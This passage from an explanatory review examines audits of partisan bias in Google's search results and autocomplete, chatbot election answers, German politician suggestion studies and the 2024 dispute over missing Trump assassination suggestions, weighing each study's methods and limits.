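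When Damião and colleagues gave each query equal weight, the "slightly Republican" share of Google's mentions fell from 83% to 72%, while the share for civil rights rose from 7% to 26%. The economy and related topics still dominated, but the result isn't robust if a change in weighting can more than triple a category. The significance tests don't resolve this problem. They treat the sample as at least 30 queries, although there were only 12 wordings, so the same wording sent from different places must have been counted more than once. Google returned mostly the same websites in every county, so repeating a wording added little new evidence.

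The study is therefore good evidence that Google's answers to a few general questions on one day were mostly about the economy and less varied than its competitors', but weak evidence that Google favours Republican topics in general.

### The radical right in European results

In Europe, Damião and colleagues counted parties instead of issues. On 6 and 7 June 2024, just before the European Parliament election, they used browsers to run six queries from Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal, in English and the local language. The queries included "european parliament parties" and "who is going to win european elections 2024?". They sorted the parties into five groups, mainly using a survey of political scientists.

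Most results came from general election sites and named no party. The percentages below cover only results that named one, and are calculated from the published differences. The poll and 2019 columns give shares of parliamentary seats.

| Party group | Google | ChatGPT | Copilot | News | Polls | 2019 election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical right | 48% | 33% | 23% | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Mainstream right | 27% | 29% | 28% | 38% | 41% | 39% |
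| Greens | 6% | 19% | 26% | 9% | 8% | 12% |
| Mainstream left | 7% | 14% | 20% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Radical left | 12% | 4% | 3% | 6% | 10% | 12% |

Damião and colleagues report that Google mentioned the radical right 30 percentage points more than polls would predict, 32 points more than the 2019 results would and 17 points more than the news did. Their supplementary table gives the gap with the polls as 24.5 points, which is probably correct because it matches the combined shortfall of the other four groups.

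The comparison with the news is the fairest of the three because the search and news figures both include foreign parties as well as domestic ones. An Irish results page that mentioned France's National Rally added to the radical right's share, although no Irish poll could include that party.

A companion study, *Cross-National Evidence of Disproportionate Media Visibility for the Radical Right* (Damião, Franco and colleagues, 2026), collected 21,528 stories from popular news sites in the five countries. The press gave the radical right more attention than its electoral support would suggest, particularly in Austria, Germany and Ireland. The pattern held across outlets, so a few partisan newspapers can't explain it. Much of the gap between Google's results and the polls therefore already existed in the news coverage.

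Even the 17-point gap may be an overestimate. The news stories cover two months, but the searches took place in the last few days, and Damião and colleagues found that the press paid more attention to the radical right in the final weeks. A baseline from the first week of June would probably have been closer to Google's results. Google also gave the radical left about twice its share of news mentions, so part of the pattern may be a preference for stories about parties at either end of the spectrum.

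The European finding is less certain for Google than for some other search engines. In a test that treated each query as one observation, Google's excess of radical-right mentions was not statistically significant relative to polls, past election results or the news, while DuckDuckGo's and Yahoo's were significant relative to all three. Google's result is still suggestive, because a test with so few queries could easily miss a real effect. Google also departed from the general pattern in Germany and Austria.

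### ChatGPT and Copilot

Damião and colleagues also collected 205 answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which could search the web, and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which could not. The radical right received 33% of ChatGPT's party mentions in the European test, close to its 31% share in the news. Copilot's figure matched the polls. Both chatbots mentioned the Greens far more often than any baseline would predict.

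In a presentation, the researchers' group, LIP's *Social Physics and Complexity* (2026), says that search engines and language models "carried" and amplified the media's unbalanced attention to the radical right. The search engines' average figures fit this claim, but the chatbots' figures don't support it. ChatGPT was 2 points above the news, which was not a significant difference, and Copilot was 8 points below it.

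In the American test, ChatGPT mentioned the two parties' topics almost equally, with each party's making up 39% of issue mentions and neutral topics making up the rest. About 53% of Copilot's issue mentions were of Republican topics and 39% were of Democratic ones. The contrast with Google is probably due partly to the format, because the researchers analysed the full text of the chatbots' answers, which can list half a dozen issues, but only the headline and address of each search result.

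The chatbot samples are small, and some of the European answers may not date from the election. The supplement dates one batch of ChatGPT answers to June 2025, a year after the vote. Copilot refused to answer a fifth of the European prompts but none of the American ones, so its European figures leave out those prompts.

Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit that monitors elections, tested four popular chatbots before the same European election. The chatbots mostly stayed non-partisan on political questions but answered practical ones badly, and even gave wrong election dates. Counting party mentions would not reveal such mistakes.

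### How a page can lean both ways

Damião and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure tone and that many of the mentions may be negative or come from left-leaning sources, so a mention does not imply support. For example, the study counts a left-leaning newspaper's attack on Trump's immigration plans towards the Republicans, and an exposé of a far-right candidate towards the radical right.

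They argue that this matters less than it seems, citing "consistent evidence" that visibility affects votes regardless of tone. In their companion study, they describe the research as mixed. In Britain, even mostly negative coverage helped the UK Independence Party, and a Danish study found that small changes in exposure could affect voting intentions, especially among undecided voters. But a study of Austrian newspapers found that how often they mentioned a party had no immediate effect on voting intentions, and other researchers found that negative coverage hurts parties. Visibility can help a party, but it isn't safe to assume that every mention does, or that all mentions help equally.

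Ratings of outlets don't show which issues the results cover. *Search engines in polarized media environment*, whose searches included 1 November, found more left-leaning than right-leaning outlets on both Google and Bing. Suppose a page has ten results, eight from left-leaning outlets and two from right-leaning ones, and that eight of the headlines are about the economy and two are about abortion. If the economy is classed as a Republican issue and abortion as a Democratic one, the page is correctly described as both 80% left by source and 80% Republican by issue. But if all eight articles about the economy argued that Trump's tariffs would raise prices, a Republican would have good reason not to accept the issue figure as a sign of favourable treatment.

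The two audits used different queries, so they can't show how often the same page leaned both ways. But Damião and colleagues saved the web address of every result, so anyone with the data could add outlet ratings and have people read a sample of the articles for tone.

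## Audits of autocomplete for political queries

Some users pick one of Google's suggestions instead of finishing their own query, so autocomplete can influence a search before there is a results page to measure. Researchers have saved millions of suggestions for politicians' names and political topics, but few looked for a party lean, and those who did had very little text to analyze.

### A few words and no sentence

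Google offers up to about ten suggestions for a query, and most add only a word or two to what the user has typed. *An Investigation of Biases in Web Search Engine Query Suggestions*, by Bonart, Samokhina and colleagues, reports that in August 2017 the search engine DuckDuckGo completed the name of Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, with "husband", "trump", "meme" and "eye roll", among others. Nobody can tell from these words whether the people searching liked Merkel or what they thought of Trump. Suggestions lack the surrounding sentence that usually lets a reader check how a partisan phrase is used in a search snippet.

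The list also changes with each letter the user types, so an auditor must decide which half-typed queries to include. News can change the list within days. Pradel, Haak and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics in Search Engine Query Suggestions for European Politicians*, saved Google's suggestions for 793 politicians twice a day in ten European countries, from January 2019 to December 2020. They measured stability with the Jaccard index, the share of distinct suggestions that appear in both of two lists. Merkel's German lists for 18 January and 1 February 2019 had seven of 11 suggestions in common, an index of 0.64. The lists for 6 and 20 June had three of 15 in common, an index of 0.2. Between those June dates, Merkel visibly shook at a public event, and "trembles", "sick" and "parkinson" appeared among the suggestions. An auditor who looked only on 20 June would have found an unflattering list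 and might have blamed Google for it.

Pradel and colleagues found no difference in this study between left-wing and right-wing politicians in how stable their suggestions were. The location of the search mattered most. The index was 0.14 lower in a politician's own country, where people presumably follow news about them more closely. Suggestions for right-wing politicians differed more between countries, but only by about 0.01 on the index for each point on a 0-to-10 ideology scale. These figures don't measure whether the suggestions were favourable.

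### Growing a tree from one query

To get more than ten suggestions, researchers can feed each one back into the search box. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing Autocomplete*, called this "recursive algorithm interrogation". It works as follows:

1. Enter a root query and save the suggestions in order.
2. Enter each suggestion as a new query and save its suggestions as branches.
3. Repeat until the tree reaches a chosen depth or no suggestions are left.
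4. For every branch, record the query, the suggestion, its place in the list and its depth in the tree.
5. Remove the words that the query and its suggestion share, so that only the new information remains. The step from "abortion" to "abortion laws 2019" becomes a step from "abortion" to "laws 2019".

The researchers released *suggests*, a free program for this, and its documentation includes a real tree of suggestions. On 21 May 2019 the program entered "abortion" on Google and followed the suggestions to a depth of four. This took about 14 minutes because search engines block programs that send queries much faster than one a second. The first list included "abortion pill", "abortion statistics", "abortion clinic" and "abortion movie". By the end the program was entering queries about *Unplanned*, an anti-abortion film released that spring, and then "cast of unplanned wedding", which has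 nothing to do with abortion.

A deep tree therefore contains more text than a single list, but some of it is off topic. It also shows only what a user could reach, and few people who start with "abortion" will follow four suggestions in a row.

Haak and Schaer (2022), in *Auditing Search Query Suggestion Bias Through Recursive Algorithm Interrogation*, summarize the earlier work's main finding on differences between search engines, which was that Google produced more suggestions than Bing, and more varied ones. A review of earlier audits in *Searching for Representation* (2021) cites the same work for showing that Google's suggestions change often. Neither finding measures political slant, but both are useful for planning an audit because a suggestion tree from one engine or one day can't stand for others.

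### Scoring a tree with a phrase dictionary

The 2018 audit of Google's snippets had a dictionary of partisan phrases and a very large set of autocomplete suggestions, but it used the suggestions only to add more queries and never scored them.

Suppose an auditor enters the name of a senator, Jane Doe, and gets six suggestions, each of which leads to three more. The only strongly partisan terms among these suggestions are "Obamacare", with a cue score of 0.91 (typical of Republicans), and "gun safety", with a score of −0.85 (typical of Democrats).

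| First suggestion | Suggestions that follow from it | Partisan cues |
|---|---|---|
| jane doe age | age height, age birthday, age 2026 | None |
| jane doe husband | husband job, husband age, husband photo | None |
| jane doe office | office address, office phone number, office jobs | None |
| jane doe polls | polls today, polls 2026, polls by county | None |
| jane doe obamacare | obamacare vote, obamacare speech, obamacare lawsuit | "Obamacare", four times |
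| jane doe guns | guns vote, guns rating, gun safety bill | "Gun safety", once |

Of the 24 suggestions, 19 contain no cue at all. The auditor could give the other five at least three different scores:

- **First list only.** The single cue is "Obamacare", so the text score is 0.91.
- **Whole tree, with repeats.** Four uses of "Obamacare" and one of "gun safety" average (4 × 0.91 − 0.85) / 5 = 0.56.
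- **New words only.** Once the auditor removes the words carried over from the query above, each cue counts once, and the score is (0.91 − 0.85) / 2 = 0.03.

The last score is the most defensible, because the repeats of "Obamacare" come from the auditor's own query. But it is based on only two phrases, and neither shows whether Google's list helps or hurts Doe, since a person who types "jane doe obamacare vote" may approve or disapprove of her vote.

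Real trees probably contain even fewer cues. In the snippet audit, 17% to 33% of snippet-page pairs had a strongly partisan term in both the snippet and the page. If a snippet has about 30 words and a suggestion adds two to the politician's name, roughly 1% to 3% of suggestions would contain a cue at the same density. Most lists of ten would have none, and a tree of 300 suggestions would have three to nine. That could be enough to compare hundreds of Republicans with hundreds of Democrats, but not to score one politician.

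### German politicians, by topic

Most audits of politicians' names have avoided this problem by sorting suggestions into topics. The idea is that voters may come to see two groups of politicians differently if Google suggests searches about families and hairstyles for one group and about ministries and policies for the other.

Before the 2017 election, Bonart and colleagues recorded what Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo suggested for searches on 629 members of the German parliament. They did this twice a day from February to June and collected 10,357 different suggestions. Only 85 appeared on all three engines, partly because the researchers searched DuckDuckGo in English and the other two in German.

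The researchers kept only single words and used a model trained on German Wikipedia and news articles to convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Words with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a clustering program could sort 3,040 words into three groups, which the researchers labelled politics and economics, personal and emotional topics, and places. They then tested whether a politician's gender, age, home state and party predicted the share of suggestions in the first two groups.

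For politics and economics, these attributes together predicted nothing. For personal topics they explained about 6% of the variation:

- Men had 2.4 percentage points fewer personal suggestions than women.
- Each extra ten years of age lowered the share by about 2 points.
- Members of the Greens had 3.9 points more than members of the centre-right CDU.
- Members of the CSU, the CDU's more conservative sister party in Bavaria, had 5.7 points more.
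- The Social Democrats and the Left party did not differ significantly from the CDU.

This isn't a left-right pattern, since the Greens are to the left of the CDU and the CSU is to its right. The CSU's figure also overstates its difference from the CDU, because the CSU stands only in Bavaria, the CDU stands everywhere else, and the model separately subtracts 3.3 points for Bavarians. A CSU politician would therefore have only about 2.4 points more than a similar CDU politician from Baden-Württemberg, the state the researchers used for comparison.

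Bonart and colleagues kept collecting Google's lists for about a year to see how quickly they changed. Rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical lists, averaged 0.98 from one collection to the next. After a year, the overlap between a typical list and its first version was still about 0.45. If every small change had been permanent, the overlap would have fallen that far in about three weeks. Many suggestions must therefore have dropped out and come back, while others stayed throughout. An audit that counts each distinct suggestion once, as this one did, gives a word that appeared for a day as much weight as one that users saw all year.

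### Eight levels deep

Haak and Schaer combined topics with suggestion trees. They chose 55 leading German politicians, including federal ministers, state premiers, party leaders and some of their predecessors. Over two days in February 2022, they entered each name into Google, first alone and then followed by each letter from a to z, which could return up to 270 first-level suggestions per name. They followed these to a depth of eight and collected 21,407 suggestions, or 8,899 different ones after removing the politicians' names. Olaf Scholz, the new chancellor, had 800, and Andreas Bovenschulte, the head of Bremen's government, had 48.

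Next they pruned the trees, cutting any branch that began with a suggestion that did not contain the politician's name. "Volker Wissing", for example, led to "wissing", which is also the name of a town. The rule also cut some political material, such as "e-car taxes" and everything below it in the tree for Annalena Baerbock, a Green politician. The researchers dropped the whole tree for Gerd Müller, a former CSU minister, because most of its suggestions were about the footballer of the same name.

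Clustering again produced three topics: politics, places and personal matters. The groupings are imprecise. "Election berlin" could fit politics or places, and "freedom day" ended up under personal matters, apparently because it is in English. Haak and Schaer report six statistically significant differences between groups of politicians. Each p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

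| Group | Difference | Variation explained | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | More political suggestions | 7.4% | 0.045 |
| Women | Fewer places | 9.6% | 0.022 |
| Current ministers | More political suggestions | 10.6% | 0.015 |
| Current ministers | Fewer personal suggestions | 9.2% | 0.025 |
| Former ministers | More personal suggestions | 10.3% | 0.017 |
| CSU politicians | Fewer political suggestions | 7.1% | 0.049 |

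None of these results would remain significant after a standard correction for running many tests. The paper reports 16 p-values, covering four groups and four outcomes, and leaves out the groups for which it found nothing. Even if those 16 were the only tests, the strictest common correction would require a p-value below about 0.003, and the smallest is 0.015. With age, the other parties and the other offices included, there were probably around 50 tests, of which two or three would be expected to appear significant by chance. The results for ministers are at least plausible, since people have more political questions about someone in office. The result for the CSU is the weakest of the six and depends on a handful of names.

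The researchers were surprised that women had more political suggestions, because they understood two earlier audits to have found fewer. One was their own *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions* (Haak and Schaer, 2021), which raised the number of German names to 3,047, although only 1,227 had full background information. The other was the 2017 study of parliament, which found a significant gender difference in personal suggestions but not in political ones, so it conflicts with the later result less than the researchers suggest.

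Ministerial office may also explain part of the gender result. The test used gender as its only explanatory variable, and half of the ministers in the cabinet that had taken office two months earlier were women. If ministers attract political searches, women in this sample would have had more political suggestions even if Google's users searched for men and women in the same job in the same way.

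### A dictionary, but not of left and right

Pradel (2021), in *Biased Political Information in Search Engines and Their Effects*, used a dictionary on suggestions, but to separate personal words from words about a politician's role. The personal list covered family, friends, leisure, the body and sexuality. The role list covered work, parties, ministries and political events. The score is:

score = log[(personal words + 0.5) / (role words + 0.5)]

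Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the score finite when a politician has no personal words or no role words. A politician with three personal words and nine role words scores log(3.5 / 9.5), or about −1. The average for members of the CDU and CSU was −1.17, or roughly three role words for each personal one.

Pradel collected Google's daily suggestions for 703 members of parliament from the September 2017 election to March 2019. She had expected more personal suggestions for left-wing politicians, because research shows that voters judge them more on character. She found no significant differences between the parties, or between men and women overall.

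Gender did matter within some parties. For women in the AfD, a radical-right party, the ratio of personal to role words was about a fifteenth of the ratio for the party's men. But only about ten of the party's members of parliament (11%) were women, so a few of them could account for much of the gap. Pradel suggests that voters may check right-wing women's political positions more closely, in which case the gap would reflect voters' behavior more than Google's.

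This study is a better test of party differences than the suggestion trees, because it covers many more names and the words it counts are public. It still can't detect favouritism, because it counts "election" as a role word whether a candidate is winning or under investigation for breaking election law.

### Language models as judges

A language model can guess what a short suggestion implies, which a word list can't do. In *Investigating Bias in Political Search Query Suggestions by Relative Comparison with LLMs*, Haak, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 to judge suggestions on 20 American political topics. The suggestions came from *Qbias* (Haak and Schaer, 2023), a public collection of Google and Bing suggestions for topics in the news.

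GPT-4 first rated each suggestion from 0 (not biased) to 100 (very biased), and 81% scored 10 or less. The researchers counted any suggestion that scored above 10 as biased, which included 678 of Google's 4,048 different suggestions (16.7%) and 1,051 of Bing's 5,009 (21%).

The model used only a few values on the scale, so the researchers didn't trust the scores to show how biased a suggestion was. Instead they gave GPT-4 pairs of biased suggestions and asked which was worse. They turned its choices into ratings with the Elo system, which chess federations use to rank players. Every suggestion starts at 1,200. Before each comparison, the system calculates the probability that suggestion 1 will "win", meaning that the model will call it the more biased of the two:

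E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R2 − R1) / 400))

R1 and R2 are the two suggestions' current ratings. The winner gains 16 × (1 − E) points, where E is its probability of winning, and the loser loses the same number. If the ratings are equal, the winner gains 8 points and the loser loses 8. If one suggestion has 1,300 and the other 1,200, the first has a 64% chance of winning, so it gains about 6 points if it wins and loses about 10 if it loses.

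Each of the 1,729 biased suggestions took part in only eight comparisons. In a simulation, this was enough to produce a ranking that had a correlation of 0.85 with the true order. That result supports the ranking calculation when the judge is sound, but the simulation didn't test whether GPT-4 is a sound judge.

Suggestions near the top of the ranking included "feminism ruined movies" and "democrats say men can get pregnant". The lowest-ranked included "abortion California" and "russia vs ucraina". These last two look like ordinary searches, but the first step had marked them as biased, so the 16.7% probably includes some false positives.

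For most topics, Google and Bing had similar average scores, but for "Republicans" and "Democrats" Bing's suggestions were more biased. The most severely biased suggestions were about Democrats. The score has no direction, so it can't show whether the search engines lean left or right. GPT-4 was told to consider political ideology, insults, false information and whether a child could read the suggestion, so an insult to Democrats, an insult to Republicans and a sexual remark could all get the same score. If many of the suggestions about Democrats mock them, as the one about pregnancy seems to, a high score for that topic would suggest a slant against Democrats.

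The labels have had little checking. Haak and colleagues read through the results and mostly agreed with them, but they had no independent human labels for any suggestion. Their agreement figures, including a correlation of 0.8 between the model's ranking and people's, come from a different task, judging how simple a text is. A model that does this well may still misjudge political bias.

### 352 American politicians

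A later project applied a similar method to names. Haak presented it as "Auditing Bias" at a conference in September 2025 (Search Engines and Society Network, *SEASON 2025* programme, 2025). No full paper appears to have followed, so the best public account is a blog post written at the conference, *Assessing Bias in Search Query Suggestions* (Bruns, 2025).

The team entered the names of 352 American politicians into Google and Bing, alone and with each letter of the alphabet, and collected about 47,000 different suggestions. Language models labelled each suggestion for topic, political stance, ideology and the presence of bias, then compared the biased ones in pairs to rank them. Google had somewhat more biased suggestions than Bing, but Bing's were more strongly biased on average. The 2024 study had instead found a larger biased share on Bing. The results may differ because that study used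 topics rather than names. On both engines, biased suggestions tended to appear further down the list.

Republicans attracted more biased suggestions than Democrats, and younger politicians more than older ones. This is the most direct evidence so far of a party difference in American autocomplete, and it fits a conservative complaint that Google treats Republicans worse. But Bruns reports no figures for the size of the difference, and there are several ways it could have arisen:

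- People may type more hostile searches about Republicans, which Google then repeats.
- The Republicans in the sample may be better known. Fame also attracted biased suggestions on Google, and the blog post doesn't say whether the comparison between parties adjusted for it.
- Some of the biased suggestions may favour the politician.
- The models may be quicker to see bias in a phrase when it is attached to a Republican's name.

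Different versions of the models produced the same overall patterns. That makes a fluke less likely, but it doesn't rule out the last explanation, because the models may share a political lean. Researchers could easily test for this by giving the models each suggestion twice, once with a Republican's name and once with a Democrat's, and seeing whether the label changes. They could also have people from both parties label a few hundred suggestions. The blog post mentions neither check.

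### Party slant, popularity and slander

No published audit has established that Google's autocomplete favours one American party. The German studies found no consistent difference between left and right, and the American ones measured a kind of bias that has no left-right direction. Many of the best-known complaints about autocomplete are about a different issue.

Autocomplete suggestions can be slanderous without being partisan. In 2012 Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, took legal action against Google because it completed her name with words such as "escort". According to Haak and Schaer, news coverage of the case led more people to search for the rumour and click on the suggestion, which made it even more popular. The harm to Wulff was serious, but it had nothing to do with her husband's party. To count such cases as evidence of party slant, an auditor would have to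 show that they happen more often to one side's politicians than to the other's.

A comparison of parties also has to account for gender. A party with more women in its ranks might receive more personal suggestions even if neither Google nor its users treat the party differently.

Popularity is the hardest factor to separate from slant. Search Engine Land's *Google says it’s not deliberately filtering “Crooked Hillary” suggested search* reported that during the 2016 presidential campaign, users who typed "lying" saw "Lying Ted", Donald Trump's nickname for his Republican rival Ted Cruz, but users who typed "crooked" did not see "Crooked Hillary", his nickname for Hillary Clinton. Google denied deliberately favouring Clinton, either by hand or automatically. The comparison doesn't show whether it did, because the two nicknames start with different words and compete with different searches.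 Ten other completions of "crooked" might have been more popular, or one of Google's filters might have removed the nickname.

A list with ten places can also make a tiny difference in popularity look like favouritism. Suppose "scandal" is the tenth most common addition to one senator's name and the eleventh most common addition to another's. Autocomplete suggests it only for the first senator, although people search for both scandals at nearly the same rate. If users click on the suggestion, the gap grows. Outsiders can exploit this by submitting the same search many times, and Haak and Schaer note that nobody can recognise a planted suggestion by looking at it.

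A convincing audit would match Republicans and Democrats who hold similar offices and are about equally famous, and collect their suggestions on the same days for several months. People from both parties would then label each suggestion as favourable, unfavourable or neutral towards the politician, without seeing the name. If Republicans still had more unfavourable suggestions, they would have good grounds to say that autocomplete shows them in a worse light. But the auditors would also need the number of searches behind each suggestion, which only Google has, to tell whether Google had added any slant of its own to what people were already typing.

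## The 2024 dispute over suggestions about the attempt on Trump's life

On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump at a campaign rally in Butler, Pennsylvania. Two weeks later, users noticed that Google's autocomplete suggested searches about attempts on other presidents' lives but not on his. Republicans accused Google of interfering in the election. Google admitted that its suggestions had failed but blamed an outdated filter.

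MRC Free Speech America's *'assassination attempt on trump'*, a Media Research Center page, reports that Google offered ten endings for "assassination attempt on", including Truman, Reagan, Gerald Ford and Lenin, but not Trump. AllSides' *Is Google Burying Trump Assassination Queries?* (2024) reports that AllSides staff with differing politics, in several parts of the country, had the same experience. When they began with Trump's name, all suggestions vanished once they had typed "trump as".

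Trump's name was also missing from some autocomplete suggestions. AP's *Google autocomplete results around Trump lead to claims of election interference* (2024) reports that users who typed "president donald" saw only "president donald duck" and "president donald regan". By 30 July some suggestions had returned. Typing "attempted assassination of" now brought up Trump, but adding "tr" removed his name again. On both days AP checked, full queries returned extensive results about the shooting.

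### The critics' case

Trump's son Donald Jr. accused Google on X of "intentional election interference", according to Fortune (2024). Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, called the missing suggestions "willful discrimination against President Trump" in a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 31 July (Marshall, 2024). He argued that if autocomplete really reflects recent searches, two weeks of heavy searching should have made the shooting appear in the suggestions. He also warned that if Google wanted to act as an editor, Congress could remove its protection under Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post.

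The Media Research Center found on Google Trends that searches for the attempt on Trump far outnumbered those for the attempts on Truman and Reagan. This was true in Virginia, the United States and the world, whether over a day, a month or 20 years. Google warns against comparing autocomplete with Google Trends, which is reasonable for small differences in popularity but doesn't explain why Google would suggest the attempt on Truman and leave out the one on Trump.

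### Google's written answer

Isakowitz (2024), Google's vice-president for government affairs in the US and Canada, replied to Marshall on 12 August that Google blocks predictions about "hypothetical political violence against current figures". He said that predictions about an attempt on Trump's life would have been inappropriate before 13 July, but that the same protections stayed in place after the shooting and blocked predictions about a real event.

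He attributed the "president donald" problem to a separate bug, which also affected searches for Barack Obama and other past presidents from both parties. Typing "vice president k" brought up no suggestions either, although Kamala Harris was vice-president at the time.

Marshall had asked eight questions, and the letter answered only some of them:

| Marshall's question | Google's answer |
|---|---|
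| Why did Google suggest the attempt on Truman but not the one on Trump? | The filter covered current figures, not historical ones |
| Who oversees the search algorithm? | None |
| Why is hiding violent suggestions better than offering up-to-date information? | Users can still type any query and get up-to-date results |
| What did Google decide about these searches after the shooting? | It began improvements once someone raised the issue |
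| What did employees write to each other about updating the feature? | None |
| Why does typing "political violence" still bring up suggestions? | None |
| Where else has Google taken the same precautions? | The filter covers categories of searches, not single events; no examples |
| When will the attempt on Trump become a search "Topic", like the one on Truman? | None |

The employees' messages would have been the most useful evidence, because they could have shown whether anyone at Google noticed the gap before the public did and decided not to fix it.

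Marshall said that Google was "openly admitting" to blocking searches about the shooting. AllSides disagreed in an analysis by a staff member it labels as leaning right. It found that Google did not admit in the letter to targeting Trump, but also that nobody had yet established whether bias played a part.

### What Google's rules forbid

Google publishes general rules against violent, hateful and sexually explicit suggestions, as well as four rules specific to autocomplete:

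- **Elections:** no predictions that people could interpret as a position for or against a political figure or party, or as a claim about participation in an election or its integrity.
- **Named people:** no predictions that link someone to disparaging or sensitive terms.
- **Serious malevolent acts:** no accusations without well-established or expert evidence.
- **Health:** no potentially dangerous medical claims.

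The election rule dates from September 2020. According to Slotkin, in *Google Will Block Its Autocomplete Suggestions For Some Election-Related Searches*, it blocks both "you can vote by phone" and "you can't vote by phone", as well as "donate to" followed by any party or candidate. The original wording, which The Next Web (2020) quotes, covered "any candidate or political party". By August 2024 Google had changed "candidate" to "political figure", which also covers politicians who aren't running for office. The rule seemed to apply to both sides in July 2024, when AllSides found that neither "Vote for Kamala" nor "Vote for Trump" brought up suggestions.

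When staff remove a suggestion by hand, they also remove close variations of it. Google says its systems are especially cautious with names and may block harmless predictions. After major news events, the systems may hold back predictions that seem likely to lead to unconfirmed rumours.

The rules on Google's help page still didn't mention hypothetical political violence in July 2026, two years after the dispute, and the election rule had the same wording as in Isakowitz's letter. Google also says it may make exceptions for predictions that help people understand current events, which would seem to cover an actual assassination attempt. Marshall therefore had good reason to question the missing suggestions, since Google's rules didn't clearly explain them.

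### How a neutral filter can leave uneven gaps

*Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022), a study by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, suggests how such a filter may work on Microsoft's Bing. The system fetches a list of likely completions, deletes those that match a forbidden pattern, and shows the best eight that remain.

If Google works in a similar way, the July screenshots make sense. For "assassination attempt on", the filter would remove the Trump suggestion from the top of the list, and those for Truman and Reagan would move up. After a user typed "trump as", nearly every likely completion would concern the assassination attempt, so the filter could remove them all.

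Such a filter can treat both parties alike and still affect one of them more. If Google blocks "assassination attempt" after the name of every current politician, the missing suggestion will be obvious only for a politician whom somebody has just tried to kill, because for nearly all the others there is no attempt to search for.

The election rule could have a lasting effect of the same kind. If one party's voters type 300 popular queries that question the vote count and the other's type 50, a filter that catches 80% of each will remove 240 from one side and 40 from the other. This difference can arise without anyone favouring a party, and whether it is fair depends on whether Google should block such queries at all.

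Crude filters also block suggestions about people by accident. Citizen Lab found that Bing did not suggest Dick Cheney, the former Republican vice-president, apparently because of his first name. When users typed "hillary clinton", Bing offered only versions with punctuation after her name, such as "hillary clinton-age". Suggestions for the right-wing broadcaster Alex Jones were restricted in nearly the same way. Someone who checked only one or two of these names could have accused Bing of suppressing either Democrats or conservatives, depending on the names chosen.

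### Why screenshots can't settle it

A screenshot can't show whether a suggestion is missing because few people searched for it, a filter blocked it or someone removed it by hand. Even Pradel and colleagues, who collected suggestions for European politicians for two years, write that they don't know how search engines filter suggestions, or whether they do so automatically or on request.

Low demand seems unlikely to explain the missing suggestions, given the Google Trends figures. But Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told AP that a search engine may average queries over a long period and usually doesn't update its model every day. A model from before the shooting would have contained few searches about it, even if they later became popular. Still, Google's explanation and the way suggestions vanished at "trump as" point more strongly to a filter.

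The fact-checking service VERIFY found that Google did not suggest "Biden assassination attempt" or "Harris assassination attempt", even with only a few letters left to type. This fits Google's account but is weak evidence for it. There had been no comparable attempt on either politician, so the suggestions may have been missing because few people searched for those phrases.

### A test that could tell

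A better test would compare queries that differ in party but are otherwise as similar as possible. Auditors could do it in five steps:

1. **Match names and events.** Pair politicians by office and fame, and violent events by type and date. Add the same endings to both names, including harmless ones such as "age".
2. **Collect suggestions repeatedly.** Enter each query at several stages of typing, from clean browsers in several cities, a few times a day for months.
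3. **Measure demand.** Keep only pairs in which people search for both queries often and about equally.
4. **Repeat on another engine.** Bing is the obvious choice. DuckDuckGo would add little, since Citizen Lab found that it uses Bing's suggestions.
5. **Count the uneven pairs.** Ignore pairs in which both suggestions appear or both are missing, and see which party loses more of the rest.

Attacks on politicians from different parties are hard to match because the victims can differ in more than party. Gabby Giffords, a Democrat, and Steve Scalise, a Republican, both survived shootings while serving in the House, but Giffords left Congress the year after the attack and Scalise stayed. A filter for "current figures" could therefore block suggested searches about him and allow them about her without considering party.

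Suppose the auditors have 200 good pairs, and in 20 of them exactly one of the two suggestions is missing. If party makes no difference, which one is missing in each of those 20 pairs is like a coin toss. A split of 14 missing Republican suggestions to 6 Democratic ones would be weak evidence of a party difference, because chance produces a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. A split of 17 to 3 would be much stronger evidence, because chance produces one at least that uneven only about 0.3% of the time.

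The three explanations would leave different patterns:

| Cause of the gap | Searches for the missing query | The other party's matched query |
|---|---|---|
| Low demand | Few | Appears only if people search for it more |
| Filter that ignores party | Many | Also missing |
| Filter or removal that affects one party | Many | Appears |

Demand for a search is difficult to measure because suggestions create some of it. Between October 2021 and April 2022, Bing users searched 13,710 times for "hillary clinton-age", a suggested phrase that few people would type unprompted, and 10,212 times for the ordinary version, which Bing didn't suggest. Removing a suggestion probably reduces searches for it, so a suppressed query could look unpopular. Auditors would do better to use search figures from before the suggestions went missing, or an outside measure such as views of the matching Wikipedia article.

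Even a clear result would not reveal a motive. A badly written filter that happened to affect more Republicans would look the same as one designed to do so. Investigators would need Google's internal records to tell them apart.

### The closest anyone has come

No published study appears to have run this test on Google for American parties. Citizen Lab came closest, with a study of Chinese politics on Bing. In December 2021, its researchers tested about 105,000 names from Wikipedia, entering each without its last letter, in full, and followed by a space. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it but Bing's own data showed at least 35 searches for it in six months.

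They then compared the censored names with 120 randomly chosen names that met the same popularity thresholds. With Bing set to the United States and English, 30 of the 32 censored names in Chinese characters belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China, such as party leaders and dissidents. Only 11 of the 120 comparison names did. The probability of such a large difference by chance was about 3 in 10^20.

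Among names in English letters, 11 of 641 censored names were politically sensitive, compared with 1 of 120 others, a difference that could easily be chance. To check whether Bing was just bad at suggesting Chinese names, the researchers compared censored Chinese names with uncensored ones. All 8 of the censored names were sensitive, compared with 18 of the 120 others, a difference that chance would produce about one time in a million.

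The researchers chose the cut-off of 35 searches partly because names above it fell into recognisable categories. This makes the test slightly circular, but the main result is too strong for that to matter much. Even this study couldn't establish why Bing was blocking the names in North America. Microsoft said it had found and fixed a misconfiguration, and Citizen Lab thought the blocking might have been unintentional because it was inconsistent.

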